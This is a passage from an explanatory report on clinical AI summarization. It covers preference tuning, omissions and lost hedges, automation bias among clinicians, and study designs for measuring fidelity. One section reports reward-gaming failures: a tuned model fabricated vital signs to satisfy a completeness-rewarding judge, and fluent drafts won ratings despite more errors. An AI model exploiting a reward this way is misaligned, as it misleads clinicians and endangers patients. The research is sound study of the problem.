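The researchers also repeated the training without the rules that protected coverage. In the new training pairs, the preferred summaries made an average of 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. The resulting models repeated themselves about five times as much as models trained with the rules, and had slightly fewer supported claims and more contradictions. They still did a little better than the untrained model on supported claims, so dropping the rules did not reduce the summaries to vague statements.

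### Safer drafts and better-liked drafts

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* used a different kind of pair. Llama 3.1 (8B) wrote discharge instructions for patients from an account of their hospital stay. Software flagged medical terms that the account did not support, and the model revised its draft to fix them. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revised draft to the original. They trained another copy to imitate clinician-written instructions. Clinicians counted the unsupported or contradicted statements in each text and rated its quality, without knowing which model had written it.

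| Model | Errors | Consistency with source | Coherence | Fluency | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.1, trained to imitate clinicians | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on revised drafts | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5, with a prompt only | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.27 |

Training on revised drafts roughly halved the errors without lowering any of the ratings. Relevance, which counts toward the average rating, rose from 3.23 to 3.90. This suggests that the model did not reduce its errors by leaving out useful content.

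Training on clinicians' own writing nearly doubled the errors, even though the text became more fluent and coherent. Invented procedures rose from 2 to 11 and invented medications from 1 to 8. The cause is probably the same as for unsupported edits.

The ratings for GPT-5 show how polish can make up for errors. GPT-5 made 36 errors, compared with 15 for the model trained on revised drafts, and the clinicians gave it a much lower score for consistency. But consistency counted for only a quarter of the average rating, and GPT-5 came out ahead. A developer who trained on that average would have favored the model with more errors. As with the medical checklists, the problem arises when a high score for one quality can offset a low score for another.

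Fidelity and preference conflicted more clearly in the Reddit experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which ChatGPT tended to choose the more detailed summaries over the more factual ones. They paired summaries with nearly identical wording, so that the model would learn about facts instead of style, and kept only the pairs on which two automatic fact-checking measures agreed. Their method had no rule to keep the number of claims steady. The summaries were also single sentences, so leaving out one risky detail could remove much of the content, whereas a hospital summary has room to replace a doubtful claim with a supported one. These differences may explain why safer clinical summaries did not become less popular, but nobody has tested this directly.

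### How the reward shapes the errors

Models trained with automated judges failed in different ways depending on the reward, whereas the erosion view predicts that tuned summaries will leave out more. A model whose judge rewarded complete notes without penalizing invention made up vital signs. Models trained on checklists that gave little weight to relevance wrote long answers in which urgent advice could get lost. When Ye and colleagues rewarded factual support without protecting detail, their model left out some detail. A developer can therefore anticipate much of the damage by listing the kinds of error that would not lower a draft's score.

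Even the rewards for factual support did not reduce every kind of error. In the test of discharge instructions, training on revised drafts cut unsupported statements from 21 to seven but left contradictions at eight. The software compared medical terms, and a sentence can contradict its source while using the same terms. This may not fully explain the result, because contradictions fell from eight to one when the same software guided revisions without training.

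Counting claims also doesn't show whether a summary includes the right ones. In the case of the woman with the cough, a summary could replace "stopped apixaban 2 weeks ago" with "lives with her husband" and get the same score, because the number of supported claims would be the same. Leaving out that she stopped apixaban might affect her care.

A score can just as easily miss uncertainty that a summary leaves out. The score for hospital summaries had categories for supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, but none for claims that were more certain than the source. If a checker counts "possible pneumonia" in the record as support for "pneumonia" in the summary, keeping the word "possible" does not raise the model's score.

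## Whether clinicians catch what a draft gets wrong or leaves out

Tuning that made drafts worse would matter much less if clinicians corrected nearly every error before signing, but they miss many of the errors that researchers plant to test them. Reports from clinicians who use these products are more reassuring, partly because clinicians can't report errors they missed.

### How people defer to machines

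Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to.

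"Omission" here means a clinician's failure to do something, whereas a summary's omission is a fact it leaves out. The second can lead to the first, as when a draft about the woman with the cough leaves out the stopped apixaban and a colleague who reads it therefore orders no scan. If the draft says she had a fever, and her doctor signs it despite having heard nothing about one, the doctor has made a commission error.

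*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. The clearest estimate it cites comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

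The radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, so having the source available did not protect them. A real product might be wrong much less than 30% of the time, so its users would see fewer bad suggestions but also have less reason to stay alert.

Training in AI use does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases after a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Physicians whose suggestions contained deliberate, serious errors did significantly worse than those whose suggestions had none. Some of that gap may reflect the benefit of good advice, since both groups had access to AI. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong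 advice lowered accuracy below its starting level.

### Messages with planted errors

Those experiments tested how clinicians respond to advice. A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues of replies to patients' messages came closer to testing how clinicians check a draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

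One of the four drafts misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two each missed an emergency, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One patient had urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The other, a child, had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

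At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed the errors in two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each draft without fixing the error. This is a problem for developers who treat a clinician's edits as a sign that the rest of the text is correct, because a clinician can improve a draft's tone without noticing that it fails to address a blood clot.

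The two missed emergencies resemble important omissions in a summary, because the drafts left out a needed warning about the symptoms. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem in the reply about the child. But the physicians missed the other errors about as often, so the experiment does not show that omissions are harder to notice. It also does not show how many physicians would have missed the same danger signs when writing their own replies, because all of them worked from AI drafts. They may also have been less careful with fictitious patients than with real ones.

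Medical Economics quotes the researchers as suggesting that physicians became less vigilant because most drafts had nothing wrong with them. If so, more reliable drafts would contain fewer errors, but clinicians might catch a smaller share of them.

### Three minutes to fix a hospital summary

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), the NYU Langone pilot mentioned earlier, tested clinicians' review of summaries specifically. Ten resident physicians edited pairs of summaries for 100 hospital stays, one written by Epic's AI tool and the other by the clinicians who had treated the patient. They spent ten minutes with the patient's chart, then had three minutes to improve each summary without knowing its source.

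| | AI summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Average words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning, by an automatic measure | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing the source. They judged the physician's version freer of fabrications and other errors in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI's in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior physicians attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. They also rated the edited AI summaries clearly more complete.

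The residents' review therefore did not make the AI summaries as accurate as the physicians' summaries. It is unclear how much the review helped, because the senior physicians did not rate the unedited drafts. The AI drafts may have contained many more errors before the residents edited them.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that the result raised concerns about automation bias. But the residents did not know which drafts came from AI, so unless they guessed, they could not have trusted a draft because AI wrote it. They may have found less that seemed to need changing in well-organized text. If so, clinicians could miss more errors when preference training makes drafts more polished, even if the training adds no errors.

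GPT-4 also could not read the records of a whole stay at once, so the tool fed it summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models should avoid this problem. The three-minute limit was strict, too, though in simulations in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of only 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted visit note.

### Why missing facts are harder to catch

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. They also take longer to check for. In the earlier example of a visit with a 150-sentence transcript and a 20-sentence note, a doctor looking for fabrications has to find support for only the 20 sentences in the note, while one looking for omissions has to consider all 150 in the transcript.

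A lost hedge is partly an error and partly an omission. If a draft shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia," a clinician can check the word that remains, but nothing in the draft shows that "possible" was dropped.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that users are more likely to defer to software when its output is difficult to verify independently. That would make omissions the errors clinicians are most likely to miss, though the evidence concerns AI output in general, not summaries specifically.

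A doctor who was at the visit can check the draft against memory. The woman's doctor may remember talking about apixaban and wonder why the note doesn't mention it. But this check gets less reliable as memory fades. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025), one of 46 clinicians who tried DAX Copilot at the University of Pennsylvania said that the history section could be quite inaccurate and needed correcting almost immediately, "while it is still fresh in memory". Even with the scribe, the clinicians closed an average of only 72% of appointments on the same day.

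Scribes may also weaken clinicians' memory of the visit, which they need when checking a draft. Another clinician in the same pilot liked that the software "allows me to not rely on my memory", and a third "quickly became comfortable" that it would capture everything critical in the history. These are real benefits, but a doctor who stops trying to remember what a patient said will find it harder to notice what the note left out.

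The reader of a chart summary often has no such memory, yet *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* makes the physician responsible for verifying the summary. To check it for omissions, the physician would still have to read the chart.

Many hospital physicians are between these extremes. April Liang, a Stanford physician who helped run the discharge-summary pilot, found AI summaries most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. In Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), she describes a summary that highlighted a patient's anemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but was important for the primary care team to know about. She "wasn't fully aware of" the anemia, so she would probably have struggled to notice if the draft had left it out.

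### Where review seems to work

Review can remove a large share of errors. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech recognition errors are wrong words, which may look odd enough to notice. Errors in a well-written AI draft are less likely to stand out in this way.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* also reports a case in which most physicians caught a fabrication. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false account, and the least experienced did not. This result is much better than the one in the message experiment, but it concerns a single, fairly conspicuous error.

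The same audit found omissions in six drafts. The researchers compared these drafts with 36 notes that physicians had written on the same cases without AI, and 21 of those notes left out the same item. The researchers concluded that the missing items were probably not very important. That is plausible, but in the other 15 notes a physician had thought the item worth recording. Physicians can also forget something important, so an omission may matter even if physicians make it too.

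The randomized trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians were adopting an AI's conclusions wholesale. The chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained software to distinguish the notes of physicians who had this help from those of physicians who didn't, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in the histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans recorded. This is good evidence against large changes in practice, but comparing whole groups of notes could easily miss a few errors that individual physicians had accepted.

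The Stanford pilot provides the most detailed evidence that review works for summaries. Every morning for ten weeks in 2025, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed hospital unit received an AI summary for each of their patients and could use or ignore it. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. Although they found omissions in 25 of the 100 summaries they assessed, they judged that 88 had no potential for harm even without editing.

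They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm. It included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, but a family doctor who read it could have thought the patient was still being treated for the original infection.

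The research paper quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* sorts the omissions into three groups. Some summaries left out plans for stable chronic conditions, some did not fully convey diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses, and some mentioned a detail without giving it enough emphasis. The paper says these omissions "were identifiable during physician review" and did not change immediate decisions about care.

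But the researchers learned about omissions from physicians' feedback, so they counted only the ones physicians noticed. If physicians noticed a problem in only half of the summaries that left something out, the true share would be 50%, not 25%. Physicians also gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't, so the feedback is weak evidence about the drafts they rejected.

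The pilot shows that physicians who were caring for the patients noticed many omissions, including missing expressions of doubt, and considered most of them harmless, but it can't show how many omissions they overlooked. The harm ratings have the same limitation, because a physician who did not notice a missing diagnosis would have had no reason to call the summary dangerous.

### What scribe users report

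Two randomized trials of ambient scribes measured mainly time and well-being. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working for two months. Physicians with a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no reliable difference. Scores for burnout and workload improved somewhat with both products, though the researchers say larger trials need to confirm this.

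The physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and there was one mild adverse event. The inaccuracies were most often omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. John Mafi, the senior researcher, said the technology needed "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". These reports are evidence that doctors who were at the visit notice some omissions, but they do not show what share.

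The other trial, reported in Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), received no money from the scribe's vendor. It involved 66 physicians and other practitioners (UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). The scribe reduced work exhaustion and saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day without lowering the quality of notes (Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*). Professional fulfillment rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

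Time saved is a poor measure of whether review works, because a clinician who checks every draft carefully will save less time than one who skims. In the pilot by Duggan and colleagues, the average time per note fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes, but one clinician complained that checking and correcting the text took at least as long as writing notes without the software. That clinician may have had worse drafts than the others or checked them more thoroughly.

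Clinicians also vary widely in how much they correct. Among the 141 British general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* who used a scribe, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Those who corrected little may have had better software or simpler consultations, or they may have missed more errors. The survey can't separate these explanations, and neither could a developer who saw only the clinicians' edits.

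Some hospitals get their safety data from the same clinicians who review the drafts. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii used Abridge's scribe to write more than 25,600 notes. The researchers judged safety from the clinicians' own assessments of 494 of those notes, or about 2%. Clinicians gave one of the top two scores to 87% of the notes for accuracy and 83% for thoroughness, and they signed 21% without any edits.

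### Links to the source

Linking each statement in a draft to its source makes fabrications and lost hedges easier to catch. If the draft about the cough says "pneumonia", the doctor can click the word and find "possible pneumonia" in the transcript. Since their experiment, Small and colleagues have worked with Epic to add citations to the AI summaries so that physicians can check facts quickly.

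Links help much less with omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to attach a link to. The Stanford results fit this pattern. The software added citations to reduce fabrications, and physicians reported far fewer fabrications than omissions. But the pilot had no version without citations, so it doesn't show how much the citations contributed to that difference.

A link could even discourage checking if readers treat it as proof without opening it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's decisions do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A citation is easier to check than an explanation because it points to evidence outside the model, but readers still have to read that evidence.

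To help doctors catch omissions, the software would have to show them which parts of the transcript the draft had not used. Most of that material would be small talk and repetition, so the software would also need to judge what was important, which is difficult for current models. In the experiment by Fox and colleagues described earlier, LLM judges did little better than chance at scoring a note lower when it left something out.

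### Warnings and confidence lights

Another approach is to tell clinicians which drafts need more attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases. That is a far higher share than most users would meet in practice.

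One group of physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues gave the benchmark figure and the traffic light to the same group, so it is unclear which of them helped.

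This is encouraging evidence that a warning can make physicians think harder about a doubtful recommendation. Such warnings may not work as well for summaries, because the three models could check a recommendation against their own medical knowledge, but to rate a summary they would have to compare it with the whole source and detect what was missing. If they were as poor at this as the judges that Fox and colleagues tested, a draft without the apixaban could get a green light, and the doctor might then check it less carefully than if there had been no light.

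A simpler aid is to tell clinicians what to look for. In Becker's Hospital Review, the NYU Langone team says that users need to know what types of error AI makes, as well as that it makes them. This could be especially useful for omissions, because it prompts the reader to look for something that isn't on the page. A doctor who knows that scribes often leave out medication changes can ask whether the patient has stopped taking anything, and may remember the apixaban that the draft left out.

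## How to measure preference and fidelity together

Developers need to measure preference and fidelity separately to know whether tuning has made summaries less faithful, because a single quality score can rise while important omissions become more common. Suppose tuning adds 0.2 points to the average score on each of two PDQI-9 items, organization and succinctness, but also raises the share of notes with an important omission from 4% to 6%. If reviewers take two points off for thoroughness whenever they notice such an omission, the extra omissions lower the average total score by at most 0.04 points, because they affect only two notes in 100. The total still rises by at least 0.36 points, although 50% more notes now leave out something important.

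Averaging the facts within a note causes the same problem. In experiments with LLM judges, Fox and colleagues calculated the share of a transcript's facts that each note covered. Complete notes averaged 0.953 and notes with a fact removed averaged 0.929, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 2.1% of complete notes, the average caught only 7.6% of the notes with an omission. When the researchers instead used the same fact-by-fact verdicts to flag any note missing a critical fact, they caught 20.6% with no more false alarms.

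### How far reviewers agree

A quality score is also hard to trust if it depends on who gives it. *One note in three* cites a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two people scored each of about 220 emergency department notes on the PDQI-9. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One note got 18 out of 45 from one reviewer and 41 from the other. The two reviewers agreed 55% of the time about whether a note omitted anything, barely more often than expected by chance.

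Those reviewers had no training in the scale, spent about three minutes on each note and saw only the note itself. One gave every note a 4 for accuracy because they could not know what had happened in the consultation. Better conditions might have produced better agreement, but a study by the scribe company Suki suggests that training alone may not be enough. In Suki's *The broken ruler* (2026), trained physicians used the PDQI-9 to score 84 paired notes in four specialties, written by two candidate versions of the company's model. Suki reports that two reviewers of the same note agreed no more often than coin tosses would, and that they did not agree at all on fabrications. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* adds that raters' consistency varied with the model that had written the note, and that a data-formatting bug had at first hidden the worst disagreement.

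Suki has a commercial interest in this result because it is developing its own way of rating notes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality*. Suki's public summaries also describe the disagreement without giving the statistics. In the company's earlier study of 97 visits, reviewers using a modified PDQI-9 showed high agreement in three of the five specialties.

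The same ratings can show high agreement on one measure and low agreement on another. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators scored 55 notes, and their ratings on each item were within one point of each other at least 96% of the time. But on a statistic that measures whether raters agree about which notes are better, where 1 is perfect agreement, the items scored between −0.07 and 0.35, and the hallucination item scored 0.00. If every note gets a 4 or a 5, two reviewers who choose between those numbers at random will always be within one point of each other, but their scores won't identify the worse notes. The statistic can also be low because the notes are about equally good, so there are few differences for raters to agree on.

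A smaller study had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, pairs of residents rated AI summaries of 31 calls. The two residents in each pair gave identical scores 62% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Averaging scores from more reviewers makes the result more reliable, but it can take many reviewers. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.07, then by a standard formula a developer would need about 53 reviewers per note to raise the reliability of the average to 0.8. Comparing two models over hundreds of notes is easier, because random disagreements tend to cancel out. Suki therefore goes too far in concluding that a higher average from an unreliable scale is no evidence of improvement. But errors that all reviewers share do not cancel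 out, so if none of them notices missing facts, adding reviewers will make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

### Checking one fact at a time

Newer tools are meant to make the reviewer's job more specific. One is the PDSQI-9, the questionnaire that Jeong and colleagues used to score accuracy. Its developers tested it on summaries that GPT-4o and two open models wrote from real records. Reviewers still rate whole summaries, though, and Suki's researchers told Fierce Healthcare that the newer instruments also have low reliability.

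Other tools break the summary into separate claims and check each one against the record. The system described in *VeriFact* (2025) matched clinicians' labels on 88.8% of the claims and 92.7% of the sentences in AI summaries. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. In a later test cited in *One note in three*, a similar checker matched clinicians' judgments on 93.2% of statements. These rates are high, but the record supported most claims in the AI summaries, so even a checker that marked every claim as supported would have matched the clinicians fairly often.

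A tool that starts from the summary also can't find omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. MED-OMIT, introduced in *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), lists the facts in the source, finds those the summary leaves out and weights them by importance. In the paper's evaluation, the weights were in line with medical experts' views. A developer needs both kinds of check, and each listed fact should include any hedge from the source. If the list says only "embolism", a draft that says "embolism unlikely" could pass.

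Clinicians' own notes are a poor standard for checking drafts. Fox and colleagues used language models to check the clinician-written notes for 98 consultations against the transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The British notes averaged 10.7 and the American notes 7.1. More than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts.

Discharge summaries have the opposite problem, because physicians include so much that is not in the source notes. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) examined 200 hospital stays and found that the notes given to the models supported only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' summaries. The models did not get medication orders or structured test results, which probably explains some of the gap.

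This makes some popular automatic scores misleading. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share, correlated mainly with how well a summary matched the physician's unsupported facts (0.49 for one model), and hardly at all with how well it matched the supported ones (0.10). A developer who tuned a model to raise ROUGE-L could end up rewarding it for guessing unsupported facts that happen to match the physician's.

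### Why LLM judges miss omissions

Many developers skip the list of facts and ask an LLM judge whether a note is accurate and complete. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works when the judge sees one note at a time, as it would in a hospital. They started with notes that covered every fact on a list drawn from the transcript, then made copies with one fact removed.

| How the judge worked | Flawed notes flagged | Complete notes flagged by mistake |
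|---|---|---|
| Scored the whole note, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Answered yes or no about the whole note, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Listed the transcript's facts in one step and checked each in another | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listed and checked the facts within a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two methods flagged complete notes almost as often as flawed ones. Rewording the question, taking more votes and having software rewrite the prompt did not make these methods usable. A judge used in the researchers' own commercial product flagged 16.4% of the flawed notes and 12.1% of the complete ones.

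Listing the facts first probably helps because it gives the model something specific to look for. The choice of model also matters. When the researchers switched to a Gemini model, an ordinary scoring prompt caught about 20% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged at most 3.6% of the complete ones.

Even with a list, the judges missed most omissions. They did better on facts graded critical, where the two-step method caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. But when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the single prompt caught four of 57 omissions and the two-step method caught none. Both methods could miss a drug allergy left out of the allergy list if the history mentioned it.

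The test may also favor these methods, since Fox and colleagues built their flawed notes from lists of facts in much the same way. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the two-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the two-step method on all ten. That is reassuring, but the physician was one of the paper's authors. The single prompt also needed a new cutoff for real scribes' notes, because it gave full marks to only 55.8% of the notes in which the earlier audit had found nothing wrong, and the original cutoff would have flagged the rest. In a study of tuning, a judge like this could pick out suspicious notes, but clinicians would still need to confirm the errors.

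### When the better model depends on the question

Dua and colleagues also show that the result of comparing two models can depend on the question asked. Llama 3.3, a general model, and Med42, a medical one, each wrote discharge summaries for the same 200 stays. Another language model then chose between the two summaries of each stay on several criteria, without being told which model had written which.

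| Question | Llama better | Med42 better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which leaves out fewer of the physician's facts that the notes support? | 48 | 98 | 54 |
| Which adds fewer supported facts that the physician left out? | 159 | 21 | 20 |
| Which has better overall clinical quality? | 77 | 86 | 37 |

In 135 of the stays, the evaluator picked a winner on both of the first two questions, and in 102 of those it picked a different model for each. On the third question, overall quality, neither model was clearly ahead. A developer who asked only that question would not have learned that Med42 usually left out less.

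No clinicians made these choices, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Some of the reversal is also expected, because a summary that includes more facts will usually omit less and add more, and Med42's summaries contained about 60 facts each, compared with about 52 for Llama's. The notes supported the added facts, so they were clutter at worst. Clinicians who compare drafts also have to choose between completeness and concision.

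### A design for measuring the trade-off

Jeong and colleagues came close to the experiment that is needed when they measured both sides of the trade-off before and after training on simulated edits. A study of preference training could go further by using real clinicians' choices and several strengths of training:

1. Set aside transcripts or records that play no part in the tuning.
2. Before anyone reads a draft, have two clinicians list the important facts and hedges in each source and settle their disagreements. For the woman with the cough, the list would include "stopped apixaban 2 weeks ago", "pneumonia possible" and "embolism not excluded".
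3. Tune one model on clinicians' choices between drafts at several strengths, such as β = 1, 5 and 10 in the formula given earlier, and keep the untuned model for comparison.
4. Have each version summarize every source with no limit on length. In a separate arm, hold the length of all the summaries to the untuned model's average.
5. Show clinicians each tuned draft beside the untuned one, without saying which is which, and record their choices.
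6. Have other clinicians check every draft against the source and the list, and count important omissions, fabrications and lost hedges.
7. Plot each kind of error against the share of comparisons that the tuned version won.

The list has to come first because a fluent draft can influence what a reader thinks is important. The clinicians also need written rules for judging importance. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the same details without such rules, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written rules, a different pair of models reached 0.66. The rules should also cover whether a fact counts as missing if it appears in the wrong section, since about a third of the facts in the researchers' notes appeared in more than one place.

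Training each version more than once would also help, because a single run can be misleading. In the experiment with invented vital signs, one of three runs produced most of the badly fabricated notes. The clinicians in step 6 need the same instructions for every version, since changing the instructions alone can multiply the error count.

In step 5, it would be useful to give half the clinicians only the two drafts and the other half the source as well. If only the first group prefers the tuned drafts, the tuning has exploited readers' inability to check them against the source. If both groups prefer them, the tuned drafts are either better or have faults that clinicians don't notice or mind even with the source.

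The simplest measure for hedges is the share of listed hedges that the draft keeps, counting only the diagnoses it mentions, as in the test by Du and colleagues. Leaving out a diagnosis is an omission, and also counting it as a lost hedge would confuse the two problems.

The results might look like this invented set:

| β | Clinicians chose the tuned draft | Important omissions, any length | Important omissions, fixed length | Hedges kept |
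|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | Not applicable | 4% of notes | 4% of notes | 80% |
| 1 | 55% | 4% | 4% | 79% |
| 5 | 62% | 6% | 4% | 71% |
| 10 | 64% | 9% | 5% | 58% |

On these figures, raising β from 5 to 10 increases preference by only two percentage points but causes important omissions in three more notes per 100. The developer would have good reason to keep β well below 10. Most of the extra omissions disappear when the length is fixed, so they come from shorter notes, and a minimum length might prevent them. The lost hedges would need a different fix, such as collecting new preference choices from raters who have the transcript open.

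### How many notes it would take

The gain in preference is much easier to detect than the harm. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two error rates, p and q, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of notes needed from each version is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of notes needed. Detecting a rise in important omissions from 4% to 6% takes about 1,860 notes from each version. To test a preference, the developer compares one percentage with an even split. Detecting a 60 to 40 preference therefore takes 7.85 × 0.25 / (0.6 − 0.5)², or about 195 comparisons, not counting ties.

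A developer could therefore confirm that clinicians like the new version long before learning that it leaves out more. In 195 pairs of notes, we would expect about eight important omissions in the old version and 12 in the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the increase. Yet in a hospital system that writes 1,000 notes a day, that increase would mean 20 more notes with an important omission daily.

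Clinicians' time is expensive, so scribe companies have good reason to stop a preference test early. Oberst and colleagues write that Abridge's side-by-side trials use a statistical method that lets the company stop as soon as the result is conclusive, without raising the risk of a false positive. This is a sound way to measure preference, but a trial that stops sooner leaves fewer notes in which to find rare errors. Abridge also screens new models with automatic measures of factuality and completeness and releases them to a small group of trained users first. The white paper does not report how large an increase in important omissions those steps could detect.

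The comparison takes less work if both versions summarize the same visits and tend to leave out the same facts. If half of the old version's important omissions recur in the new version's notes, about 1,175 visits would be enough. Choosing difficult visits helps even more. If omissions rose from 20% to 30% in such visits, about 290 notes from each version would be enough to detect the increase. But it is hard to know which visits will be difficult. In the audit of three scribes, consultations that researchers wrote with deliberate traps produced fewer faulty notes than ordinary British recordings. A sample of difficult visits also can't show how common omissions are in everyday use.

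Automated checking could save the most time. The single prompt that Fox and colleagues tested costs about five cents a note. If it performed as well on the developer's notes as it did in their test, catching 58.9% of critical omissions and wrongly flagging 6.2% of notes without one, these would be the approximate numbers needed to detect the rise from 4% to 6%:

| Method | Notes from each version | Notes that clinicians read in total |
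|---|---|---|
| Clinicians check every note | 1,860 | 3,720 |
| The judge's flags are taken as they are | 11,400 | None |
| The judge screens the notes and clinicians check those it flags | 3,200 | 570 |

Besides being large, the second method could give a misleading result. The rise in omissions would increase the share of flagged notes by only about one percentage point, from 8.3% to 9.4%. If tuning also changed the notes' style in a way that caused slightly more or fewer false alarms, that change could imitate or hide the whole effect. The third method largely avoids this problem because clinicians discard the false alarms. It still depends on the judge catching the same share of omissions in both versions' notes, which the developer could test by having clinicians read a random sample of the notes the judge did not flag.

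A study may find no significant increase because it was too small, so that result alone does not show that tuning is safe. If tuning left the true rate at 4%, a developer would need about 6,000 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of one percentage point or more.

### What current guidance asks for

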